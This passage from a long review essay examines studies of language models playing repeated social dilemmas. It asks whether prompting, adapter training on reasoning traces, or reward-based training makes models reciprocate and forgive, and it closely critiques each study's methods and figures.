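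The paper's description of the models as generous is harder to accept than the rest. The paper measures forgiveness as the share of a partner's defections that a player answers with cooperation in the next round, so a player that always cooperates gets a perfect score. Its main text describes the models' traits without giving their scores or naming the models. Its other results also count against the description, because the models' lead in points grew over the course of their games. With these payoffs, the point difference changes only in rounds where exactly one player defects, and it shifts by 5 points in that player's favor. The growing lead therefore means that the models defected while their partners cooperated more often than the reverse. Neither tit-for-tat nor a more generous version of it ever finishes ahead of its partner.

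Singh and colleagues acknowledge something like this in their conclusion, where they describe the models as often preferring exploitation to lasting mutual benefit. Their comparison with ten human players is no clearer. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust to a change in its opponent's strategy and people took 5.4, yet they list among their contributions a finding that the models adapt worse than people. The tournament is reasonable evidence that some models in 2025 could already reciprocate with a variety of partners, but much weaker evidence that they could forgive, which GPT-4 clearly failed to do in other experiments.

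## How much cooperation returns without any training?

Changing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a new prompt restores cooperation, the model could already cooperate when prompted the right way. But the prompt may have supplied part of the answer. It can mention a fact about the partner and let the model draw the conclusion, or it can specify how to respond to each move. In the second case, the same cooperation rate is much weaker evidence that the model can work out a cooperative strategy itself.

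### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known failure to forgive, by GPT-4, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They published a longer version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, with more models and an experiment on people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its play is a historical starting point, not a guide to current models.

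The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and were told its length. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got nothing. The two moves appeared in the prompt as F and J. The models played each other and three scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, whatever the model did.

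GPT-4 never defected against the constant cooperator or against a copy of itself. Against the partner that defected once, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, as a grim trigger player would. GPT-4 was unforgiving, as Akata and colleagues say, but their other label, "selfish", fits badly because GPT-4 reciprocated the constant cooperator's cooperation and earned 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting.

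GPT-4 also scored more by refusing to forgive. It scored 90 against the partner that defected once, and the partner scored 10. A tit-for-tat player would have retaliated once and then cooperated, scoring 0 + 10 + 8 × 8 = 74 points, and the partner would also have scored 74. Permanent defection therefore gained GPT-4 16 points but lowered the pair's total by 48. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that permanent defection is an equilibrium in a game of known length. They also found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when they varied the chance of another round, so it probably wasn't defecting because of reasoning about the end of the game.

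They then tested whether changing the prompt or the game would make GPT-4 more cooperative. New labels, a different order of options, cover stories, longer games and payoffs in dollars made little difference, although two versions with payoffs in coins did produce more joint cooperation. Next they told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then cooperate in every remaining round. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the most anyone can get from this partner. It's hard to call this a failure to forgive, because the partner never retaliates and a player trying to maximize points has no reason to cooperate with it.

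According to Akata and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3 when it was told that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. The partner defected in round 1, GPT-4 retaliated in round 2, and by round 3 it had seen the partner cooperate. Tit-for-tat makes the same moves. The added sentence therefore seems to have restored the milder kind of forgiveness, resuming cooperation once the partner does, without making GPT-4 cooperate unconditionally.

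This is suggestive evidence for a latent ability, because the sentence in the prompt doesn't mention cooperating, retaliating or forgiving. But it does offer an excuse for the defection, and people respond to the same excuse. Akata and colleagues took the idea from an experiment in which players forgave more when they knew that others could err. They illustrate the effect with only one game, in which the model always gives its most likely answer. It would have helped to test the same sentence against the player that always defects, since a model that keeps cooperating through ten rounds of defection isn't reciprocating.

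### Asking for a prediction first

Akata and colleagues designed their other successful prompt for a different game, the battle of the sexes. The two players score only if they pick the same option. Each option gives 10 points to one player and 7 to the other, so they prefer different ones. People often settle this by taking turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two matched in only half the rounds.

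GPT-4 could predict the alternation, however. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only observing the game. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating too. As player 1, it now matched the partner in 80% of rounds. As player 2, it did worse than before, at 30%, so the prompt didn't work reliably. In the games where the prompt did work, it led GPT-4 to act on a pattern it could already predict.

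Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the battle of the sexes, the step raised people's scores and made matching choices more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's scores didn't detectably change (P = 0.64), but mutual cooperation became slightly more frequent (coefficient 0.24, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.42). If that coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, it would raise a rate of 50% to about 56%. Some of the increase may have come from people cooperating more, because a round counts only when both players cooperate. The researchers didn't test the sentence about mistakes with human players.

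### Changing the game instead of the advice

Another approach is to change the game instead of giving the model advice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all told to maximize their own points. They played the same four kinds of game as in *The Memory Curse*, first as single rounds and then with "cooperation mechanisms" added. In single rounds the models nearly always defected, as selfish players should, except for the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

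Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but each model saw its new partner's record. Under *mediation*, players could hand their move to a mediator with a published plan. Under *contract*, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
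|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 |

*Percentage of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved on average, calculated from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. Zero means that everyone defects. In the first two games this equals the cooperation rate, with later rounds weighted by their chance of happening.*

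The repetition row matters most here. Its prompt added the chance of another round, a record of play and a remark that a player's moves may influence the others later, but didn't recommend cooperating. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 10% to 77%. Regardless of how GPT-4 played in 2023, these models cooperate much more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In explaining their moves, they mostly cite their own payoff and equilibrium, and only occasionally reciprocity.

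Repetition gives players both future rounds to consider and a record of past moves, though, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Tewolde and colleagues did try three probabilities of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, from 70% to 90%, and found little difference. With their payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector), the threat of permanent defection is again enough to sustain cooperation when that probability is at least 50%, so a player who had worked this out would cooperate at all three values. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignore the future. Probabilities below 50% would have been a better test of whether they do.

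Reciprocity looks weaker in the reputation rows. With changing partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Cooperation may have stayed low because the models punished defection without rewarding cooperation.

Contracts and mediators did best overall, but most of that success isn't evidence about reciprocity, because the mechanism removes the temptation to defect. If each cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma collects 2 points from the other player, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does. Defecting earns only 1, so even a player who has never heard of reciprocity should cooperate.

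The mediators are more revealing because the models wrote the plans themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator has to cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does. Otherwise, a player could stay out and exploit the one who delegated. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models' proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. So at least some of these models can devise a conditional rule that sustains cooperation without being given one. It is less clear whether they would follow such a rule over many rounds of their own play.

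Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, set models a similar task more directly by asking for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The format of the request changed how well the aggressive strategies did against the cooperative ones, so results from this method also depend on wording.

### Telling a model what kind of player it is

Personality prompts give a model a value but don't specify a strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a model play a ten-round public-goods game in English or Vietnamese. The prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish, but it also included an instruction for every player to maximize its own payoff, which works against the cooperative description.

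Giving the three models a one-word selfish personality nearly eliminated cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral Large 1% and GPT-4o never. In ten games with three players and ten rounds, 2% would be six contributions out of 300. Huynh and colleagues conclude that the models' own biases resist such prompts, and they single out Claude for staying prosocial, but these rates hardly support either claim.

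The models differed more under the cooperative description. GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both. The largest gap between the languages was 29 percentage points, although the game and personality were meant to be the same. Some players also kept contributing late in the game while others in their group defected, which could be generosity or a failure to take account of what the others did. Without a scripted partner, one can't tell whether the word "cooperative" produced reciprocators or unconditional givers.

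The study also includes a prisoner's dilemma, but its description is hard to trust. Huynh and colleagues label Option A as defection, which is right only if the numbers in their payoff table are penalties, yet they rank them as gains. The public-goods results don't have this problem.

### Giving the model the whole rule

The most explicit kind of prompt contains the strategy itself. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used one as a baseline for agents trained with rewards. They gave it to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, without further training. The model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the moves labelled A and B. The prompt named tit-for-tat and defined it: play A in the first round, then copy the other agent's previous move. The prompt described this as crucial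 twice.

The prompted model played against an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, copies of itself and the trained agents. A perfect tit-for-tat player would average 3 points a round with the cooperator or its own copy. Against the defector it would lose the first round and draw the other nine, averaging 0.9 points to the defector's 1.4. Piche and colleagues judge that the prompted model's play was tit-for-tat-like. But its payoffs against the two fixed partners and its own copy are not evidence that it forgives, because a grim trigger player, which never forgives a defection, would earn the same.

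The same approach failed in two richer games. In one, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each proposes how many of each to keep, and the value of each kind of item changes every round. The prompt defined cooperation as giving each item to whoever values it more, and splitting it when the values are equal. Suppose hats are worth 10 to the model and 1 to its partner, books are worth 1 to the model and 10 to its partner, and balls are worth the same to both. The model then cooperates by claiming all the hats, no books and five balls. In the next round, the same proposal might be greedy or foolish. To copy the partner's last move, the model first has to work out whether that move was cooperative, given the values at the time.

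The other game has a single item, ten coins, whose value to each player depends on a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages before they make their proposals, so the rule in the prompt also had to cover lying. Even with the rule in its prompt, the model did not achieve the trained agents' robust cooperation in either game. Perhaps it was willing to reciprocate but misjudged the partner's moves, got the proposals wrong, or lost track of a longer instruction.

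### How much of the answer is in the prompt?

These prompts can be put in rough order by how much they give away.

| What the prompt supplies | Example | What the model still has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the situation | The partner can make mistakes (Akata and colleagues); the game will probably go on (Tewolde and colleagues) | See why the fact matters and decide what to do about it | GPT-4 resumes cooperating in round 3; newer models go from 10% to 77% |
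| A request to think ahead | Predict the partner's move, then choose (Akata and colleagues) | Make the prediction and connect it to its own move | Slightly more mutual cooperation with people |
| A general value | "You are cooperative" (Huynh and colleagues) | Decide what the value requires after a defection | Strong effect that varies with language |
| A named strategy | "Play tit-for-tat", with no definition | Recall the rule and apply it | None of these studies isolates it |
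| A full decision rule | Copy the partner's last move (Piche and colleagues) | Apply it | Works in the prisoner's dilemma, not in two richer games |

A player who considers only the partner's last move must decide how to open, how to respond to cooperation and how to respond to defection. Each decision has two options, so there are eight possible rules. The full tit-for-tat prompt specifies all three decisions, which leaves one rule. "You are cooperative" more or less specifies the opening and the response to cooperation, but not the response to defection, where a player shows reciprocity and forgiveness. The sentence about mistakes doesn't fully specify any of the three, but it influences the response to defection.

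The prompts are ordered by how much they reveal about the right move, which is different from how much they reveal about the game. The most informative fact anyone gave GPT-4 was its partner's exact plan, and GPT-4 used it to defect in every round. The order also doesn't rank prompts by effectiveness. Liu and colleagues asked models to think ahead by telling them to maximize their long-run total, yet cooperation usually declined.

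If a model succeeds when given the full rule, that is evidence that it can carry out reciprocity by finding its partner's last move in the record and repeating it. Presumably it could also follow the opposite rule and play B after every A, so its success doesn't show that it understands why reciprocity is beneficial. Testing whether the model can work out the rule requires giving it the payoffs and the prospect of further rounds without stating the rule, as Tewolde and colleagues did. A model that knows tit-for-tat sustains cooperation might still choose to defect, because it expects its partner to defect or because it takes "maximize your points" to mean the points in this round.

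A model's ability to execute the rule still matters for judging a training run. If an untrained model with 7 billion parameters can play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when told how, then a run that gets it to reciprocate in that game didn't have to teach it to keep track of its partner. At most, the run taught it when to do so or made it more inclined to. This argument doesn't apply to the game with hats, books and balls.

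A prompt that fails is much weaker evidence than one that works, because a different wording might have succeeded. One success is enough to show that a model can cooperate, provided that its cooperation depends on the partner's moves. Wording matters a good deal in these games. Huynh and colleagues got different cooperation rates by translating a prompt. Piche and colleagues found their models sensitive to the format in which they had to state a move, and settled on one that worked well enough. Liu and colleagues got full cooperation from one model in the trust game by no longer asking for written reasoning. GPT-4 still didn't forgive defections after nearly every change of label, currency and cover story, but it did when the prompt included one sentence about mistakes.

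## What did a small adapter trained on reasoning recover?

*The Memory Curse* provides the most direct test so far of whether a little training can restore cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on about 1,750 pieces of reasoning from the public-goods game. With the adapter and 80 past rounds in view, Mistral-7B cooperated in 96% to 100% of its decisions across all four games, compared with 17% to 85% without the adapter. Cooperation in self-play was therefore easy to restore, but it is much less clear whether the model also reciprocates or forgives, because it only played against copies of itself.

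Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking words, such as "future" and "reputation", and reactive words, such as "risk" and "betray", in the models' reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking words averaged 50% of the matched words in the ten combinations of model and game where cooperation held up, and 34% in the 18 where it declined. To test whether forward-looking reasoning caused the cooperation, they trained a small adapter to make a model reason this way and checked whether cooperation followed. They present the adapter as a test of this hypothesis rather than a practical remedy for the decline.

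### Choosing the training traces

Liu and colleagues started with reasoning that six models had written while playing the three-player public-goods game, with 0 to 80 past rounds shown to them. They narrowed this reasoning down in five steps.

| Step | Rule for keeping a trace | Traces left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Contains a forward-looking term | About 72% of the corpus |
| Random sample | Balanced across source models and history lengths | 12,000 |
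| Scores from Llama-3.3-70B | At least 9 out of 10 for forward-looking content, 9 for coherence and 7 for specific use of the history | 5,124 |
| Word count | More forward-looking words than reactive ones | 4,285 |
| Limit on near-duplicates | At most three traces with the same first 50 characters | 1,843 |

They trained on 1,751 of these traces and held back 92 to check progress. They kept traces with the same opening on the same side of the split, because otherwise 54% of the held-back traces would have shared an opening with a training trace, and the check would have been too easy.

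None of the five rules concerns the action the model chose, but 98% of the traces that passed the style filter ended in a contribution, which would leave only about 35 defections in the training set. The seven models in the main experiment contributed in about 60% of their public-goods decisions, averaged over all nine history lengths. If the source models contributed at a similar rate, selecting for style raised the share of traces ending in a contribution from roughly 60% to 98%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that the model merely learned which action to output.

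### The training run

The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an early post-trained version of Mistral-7B whose cooperation had declined in all four games. In training, it had to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of a trace from the text before it. The loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. For a batch of B traces, Liu and colleagues minimized

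L = (1/B) × Σ wᵢ × (average loss per token in trace i), where wᵢ = (forward-looking score × specificity score)/100.

Averaging within each trace stops long traces from dominating. The weights wᵢ, which were meant to favor the best examples, probably made little difference. The filter had already removed every trace with a forward-looking score below 9 or a specificity score below 7, so the weights can only range from 0.63 to 1.

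The formula also applies to the action at the end of a trace. The action takes up only a few tokens, so it contributes little to the loss, but it was the same in 98% of the examples, which makes it one of the easiest things in the data to learn.

With 16 traces in a batch, one pass through the data takes about 110 updates, and the three passes took about 330. For a table of a × b weights, an adapter of rank r adds r × (a + b) new weights. Liu and colleagues used rank 16 on seven tables in each of the model's layers. *Mistral 7B* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives the dimensions that determine the sizes of those tables.

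| Tables in each layer | Size of each | Adapter weights for each | Adapter weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output (2) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Attention: key and value (2) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 81,920 | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 4,096 × 14,336 | 294,912 | 884,736 |

This comes to 1,310,720 weights per layer. The model has 32 layers, so the adapter has 41,943,040 weights, or about 0.6% of the model's 7.2 billion.

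The adapter is small compared with the model, but it has many weights for the amount of data it was trained on. The prompt told the source models to keep their reasoning within 500 words, so the 1,751 traces should contain fewer than 900,000 words in total, which leaves nearly 50 adapter weights per word.

### Cooperation before and after

| Game | Before training | After training | Highest rate without training |
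|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 (no written reasoning) |
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 (no written reasoning) |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | 52.4 (78 invented cooperative rounds) |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 | 72.8 (no written reasoning, 40 visible rounds) |

*Mistral-7B's cooperation rates in percent, from Liu and colleagues. The "before" and "after" columns are for 80 visible rounds with written reasoning. The last column gives the model's best result in any of the paper's other conditions.*

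In the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, the untrained model already cooperated fully with its own copies when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so it could evidently sustain cooperation. The adapter restored this cooperation in a setting where reasoning had disrupted it.

The evidence from the trust game is less clear. The untrained model's best average there was 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 38.5 points over three runs. Two runs at 100% and one at 18% would produce those figures, so the model could probably sustain full cooperation in this game too, though not reliably. Training took the model well beyond its previous best only in the traveler's dilemma.

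Longer histories also no longer reduced cooperation after training. In the trust game, the trained model cooperated in 92.1% of its decisions with two visible rounds and in 100% with 80.

The traveler's dilemma results are unstable. The trained model averaged 81.7% with 5 visible rounds, 74.4% with 20 and 86.4% with 40, with standard deviations of 25 to 45 points. Liu and colleagues explain that 12% to 25% of the runs at these lengths, or one or two of the eight, collapsed as the players repeatedly undercut each other. The 95.9% at 80 rounds may be partly luck. If it comes from three runs, the usual number in this paper, a one-in-four risk of collapse per run would still leave a 42% chance of seeing no collapse.

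The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the "before" figures come from the main experiment, which ran the models on a commercial hosting service, while the trained model ran on separate software. This can change a model's answers slightly. It is very unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points or more, but running the untrained model on the same software as the trained one would have settled the question.

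Liu and colleagues checked for side effects with four general benchmarks. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 33.0% to 35.4%, which could be chance. Its score on the trivia questions of TriviaQA fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. Its scores on two programming tests also fell, from 34.2% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 2.4% to 1.8% on HumanEval, where the drop is one problem out of 164. So the adapter did no broad damage. But a model that had learned to cooperate with everybody could get the same scores, since none of these tests involves another player.

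### Does transfer rule out a memorized label?

The training traces all came from the public-goods game, where the contributing action is called A0. Liu and colleagues argue that if the adapter had only taught the model to output "A0", it shouldn't have helped in games where cooperation has a different name. They point to the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative action is A3, the highest claim, and the prisoner's dilemma, where the labels are "Option A" and "Option B", which never occur in the training data.

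The argument works for one game at most. In the trust game the cooperative action is A0, as in training, so a memorized label would also produce the rise from 34.8% to 100%. The paper contradicts itself about the prisoner's dilemma, because its appendix labels the moves A0 and A1, with A0 as the cooperative one. Even if the prompts used "Option A" and "Option B", the cooperative option probably came first, as in the public-goods game, and a habit of choosing the first option would have produced cooperation. The untrained model also cooperated 85% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, which left little room for improvement.

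The remaining game, the traveler's dilemma, provides good evidence. A0 is the lowest claim, so a model that had memorized the label would have defected constantly, but the trained model made the highest claim 95.9% of the time. Something more general than a label must have carried over. The collapsed runs complicate this a little, because players who keep undercutting each other also end at A0, the same action a memorized label would produce. Liu and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether those runs fell one claim at a time or jumped straight to A0.

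The transfer is the study's best evidence that Mistral-7B had a latent ability, before training, to recognize the cooperative action in an unfamiliar game. No public-goods trace explains that a claim of 5 is the cooperative move in the traveler's dilemma, so the model had to work that out from the payoffs, presumably by looking for the outcome that is best for both players. However, a player needs this ability whether it reciprocates or cooperates unconditionally.

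### Is the reasoning style separate from the action?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapter instilled a general tendency to reason about the future, but their measure counts cooperative language as forward-looking. The forward-looking list in their appendix contains stems for "mutual cooperation", "maintain cooperation", "continue cooperating" and "forgive", while the reactive list contains "punish", "retaliate" and "exploit". A trace that recommends contributing will usually match the forward-looking list more often than the reactive one. As expected, 98% of the selected traces end in a contribution.

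This matters especially for reciprocity, because a reciprocal player needs to think about retaliation. In one of the paper's examples, a public-goods game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B planned to keep defecting while the others did, contribute once both of them contributed, and then reciprocate. This plan is tit-for-tat for a group of three, but Liu and colleagues present it as an example of reasoning that has become too defensive.

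If the filter used the word lists printed in the appendix, it would have rejected this trace. The rule requires more forward-looking words than reactive ones, and the trace has one of each ("reciprocate" and "exploited"). The filter allows some mentions of retaliation, but it favors traces that focus on the benefits of cooperating over traces that contain plans for responding to defection. A model would need the second kind to learn reciprocity.

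The study also doesn't establish that the new cooperation depends on the new reasoning. Liu and colleagues report how often the trained model cooperated but not how its reasoning changed, although they had the word lists to measure it. They don't report how it plays when the prompt asks only for an action, either. If it still claimed 5 in the traveler's dilemma without writing any reasoning first, the adapter would have changed its preference for cooperative actions directly, and the forward-looking text might have little effect on its choice.

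Another check would be to tell the trained model that the current round is the last. Its cooperation should then fall if it depends on the effect on later rounds, and stay the same if the model has learned to cooperate by default.

### Whose reasoning did the model learn?

Six models wrote the training traces. If they came from the seven in the main experiment, at least five of them were larger than Mistral-7B, and the adapter may have taught Mistral-7B arguments it couldn't have produced itself. The initial sample of 12,000 was balanced across the six, but the filters could easily have favored some of them, and Liu and colleagues don't give the mix in the final set. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored the traces, contributed in nearly every public-goods round once it could see a past round. If it was also one of the six, some of the traces it scored were its own.

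Liu and colleagues adapted the method from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which used it to teach reasoning behaviors to a model. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number. After the same training with rewards, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen had checked its work and abandoned failed attempts from the start, while Llama rarely did either. Llama caught up with Qwen when the researchers first trained it on examples of these behaviors written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave it the same training with rewards.

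Gandhi and colleagues say that Llama initially lacked these behaviors and that their examples can induce them. So a short training run on another model's reasoning is not by itself evidence that the student could already reason that way.

They also made comparisons that the adapter study lacks. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when they trained it on examples with empty reasoning or with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. When they trained it on examples with the right kind of reasoning but wrong answers, it did as well as with correct answers. They could therefore attribute the improvement to the reasoning rather than to its length or the answers.

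Liu and colleagues report only one adapter. They did not train a second one for comparison, such as on a random sample of public-goods traces or on forward-looking traces that end in defection. Their results therefore do not rule out that any set of traces with 98% cooperative endings would have worked as well.

Mistral-7B may not have needed the other models' arguments. Its prompt already included an instruction to think about the long run. With reasoning and two or more rounds of history, the untrained model contributed in half to three quarters of its public-goods decisions, so it was already producing plenty of reasoning that ended in cooperation. Three 500-round games with three players yield 4,500 reasoning traces at each history length. An adapter trained only on the forward-looking traces among these would make a stronger case for elicitation, because the model would have written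 all the training data itself.

### What happens after a defection?

The simplest rival explanation is that the trained model cooperates whatever its partner does, and its self-play scores can't rule this out. Liu and colleagues never ran the obvious test, which is to pair the trained model with a partner that always defects. They also ran their experiments with mixed history lengths and edited records only on models without the adapter.

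For the same reason, it's uncertain whether the adapter fixed the model's response to a long history. Visible defections drive the decline in cooperation, but trained copies that cooperate from the start see 80 rounds of cooperation. They may still respond to a history of defections exactly as the untrained model does. Showing the trained model 80 rounds played by the untrained model would test this directly.

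In self-play on the public-goods game with 80 visible rounds, a cooperation rate of 99.9% means four or five defections in 4,500 decisions, if all three runs lasted 500 rounds. Each defection would have stayed visible for up to 80 rounds without ending cooperation. The trained model therefore tolerates an isolated defection, as either a forgiving player or an unconditional cooperator would.

The trust game with two visible rounds is more informative because its 92.1% cooperation rate implies about 240 defections in 3,000 decisions. A steady 92%, varying by only 0.4 points between runs, doesn't fit a pair of error-prone tit-for-tat or grim trigger players. Unconditional cooperators who defect by mistake 8% of the time would produce that rate, as would generous tit-for-tat players who forgive one defection in three and make mistakes 3% of the time (treating the game's two roles as alike). Liu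 and colleagues could use their existing data to distinguish between these two explanations by counting how often each player cooperated right after its partner defected.

The collapsed runs in the traveler's dilemma are evidence against a purely unconditional habit, at least in that game, because a player that always claims 5 would never lower its claim. The runs are also evidence against forgiveness, because the trained copies didn't return to high claims once the undercutting began.

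Models of this kind could plausibly cooperate unconditionally. *SODE* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Llama model tended to cooperate at least as much after its partner betrayed it as before, and a Gemma model cooperated only slightly less. Models trained to reason responded much more sharply to betrayal. An adapter that made Mistral-7B cooperate regardless of what its partner did would only have moved it closer to how some instruction-tuned models already play.

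Liu and colleagues later included suitable test material among the scripted records of play in *CoopShift*. In one record, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then only the tested player does. In another, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds and then everyone does. The tested player's recent moves are cooperative in both, so a model that merely repeats them would cooperate either way, even though the records look like tests of reciprocity and forgiveness.

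Two of the other records avoid this problem. The tested player has always defected in both, but its partners have always cooperated in one and always defected in the other. A reciprocal model should cooperate more after the record with cooperative partners, while a model that cooperates out of habit should cooperate equally after both. *CoopShift* does not test the adapter with these records.

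## What happens when models are trained on rewards or on demonstrated choices?

The adapter trained on reasoning traces made Mistral-7B cooperate with its own copies, but nobody tested how it responded to a defector. Other researchers have specified the desired behavior more directly, by rewarding particular moves or by giving a model worked examples of the right choice. Some of the resulting models reciprocated. But very similar training made the same models defect steadily, so if a model quickly learns to cooperate, that is weak evidence that it was inclined to cooperate before training.

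### Four rewards for the same game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes a choice, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. The model played a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of the usual 5, and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. The researchers disguised the game by calling the moves action1 and action2. They showed the model the payoffs and the previous round, and asked it to name the move that would earn the most points, without explaining its choice.

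The researchers compared four rewards. In the table, m is the number of points the model gets in a round and p is the number its partner gets. The middle columns, calculated from the payoffs, give the extra reward for cooperating rather than defecting in that round.

| Reward | Formula | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game (selfish) | m | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
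| Utilitarian | m + p | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | +3 | 0 | Any rule that answers cooperation with cooperation |
| Game plus deontological | m − 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise m | +2 | −1 | Tit-for-tat |

*Under every reward, an answer other than the two permitted moves earns −6.*

The last column assumes that training credits each move only with the reward from its own round, which is probably what happened. Tennant and colleagues used a standard software library, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) notes that the library's default version can only treat each answer as a separate episode. The selfish model's behavior also suggests that moves were credited this way. Against a tit-for-tat program, it learned to defect nearly every time, which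 is the best strategy for a one-round game. Tennant and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium strategy, but even over two rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 4 + 1 points, while cooperating earns 3 + 3.

Each training run lasted 1,000 episodes of five moves against tit-for-tat, or three against a second Gemma that was learning at the same time, so a run took only 5,000 or 3,000 moves. The adapter had about 5% as many weights as the model. Tennant and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it in ten games of five moves against a partner that moved at random. Such a partner often defects, so these games show how a model responds to defection.

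The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, whatever its partner had done on the previous move. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it might have been unable to take that move into account, but its reward also gave no incentive to do so, because cooperating earned 2 points more than defecting whatever the partner did.

The deontological reward comes closer to reciprocity. It penalizes defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, so it discourages continuing to punish a partner that has returned to cooperation. But after a partner defects, both moves earn zero. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat therefore all get a perfect score, and the reward can't determine how the model treats a defector. During training the model came to prefer cooperation in general. Tennant and colleagues write that in later tests it mostly defected after a defection, which is hard to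 reconcile with its absence from their list of models that copied defections more often than chance.

Only the combined reward specifies tit-for-tat. Against the tit-for-tat program, the model trained on this reward cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against a cooperator, as a tit-for-tat player would. Each episode began from a random previous round, after which two tit-for-tat players would cooperate throughout, defect throughout or take turns defecting, for an average cooperation rate of 50%. The model's reciprocity was less clear when the moves had new labels. It copied defections more often than chance, but Tennant and colleagues don't list it among the models that copied cooperation.

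### Retraining a selfish model

In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for 500 more. Cooperation rose, though not as far as after 1,000 episodes of moral training. In the later tests, the retrained models played much like models that had never had selfish training. The researchers call this "unlearning", by which they mean changing which principles take priority rather than removing knowledge.

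The experiment shows that training on 2,500 moves against tit-for-tat can largely reverse a selfish habit that 2,500 earlier moves created. It doesn't show that Gemma was cooperative before training. The untrained model usually failed to give a permitted answer to this prompt, even when the researchers added a description of a moral value, so there is no original cooperation rate to compare with.

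The trained models also played four other games, with moves labelled action3 (cooperate) and action4 (defect). The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them. The utilitarian model, which was trained to maximize the players' joint points, cooperated in all four, including one where defecting was the better choice for that goal. In that game, both players get 4 points if they both choose action4, 1 point if they both choose action3, and nothing if they differ. With a random partner, action4 earns the pair 4 points on average and action3 earns 1.

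The order of the moves seems to have mattered more than their payoffs. When Tennant and colleagues kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The deontological model was also very likely to choose action3 when the prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs. By contrast, the reasoning-trace adapter still cooperated in a game where the cooperative move had a different label.

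### Four hundred worked examples

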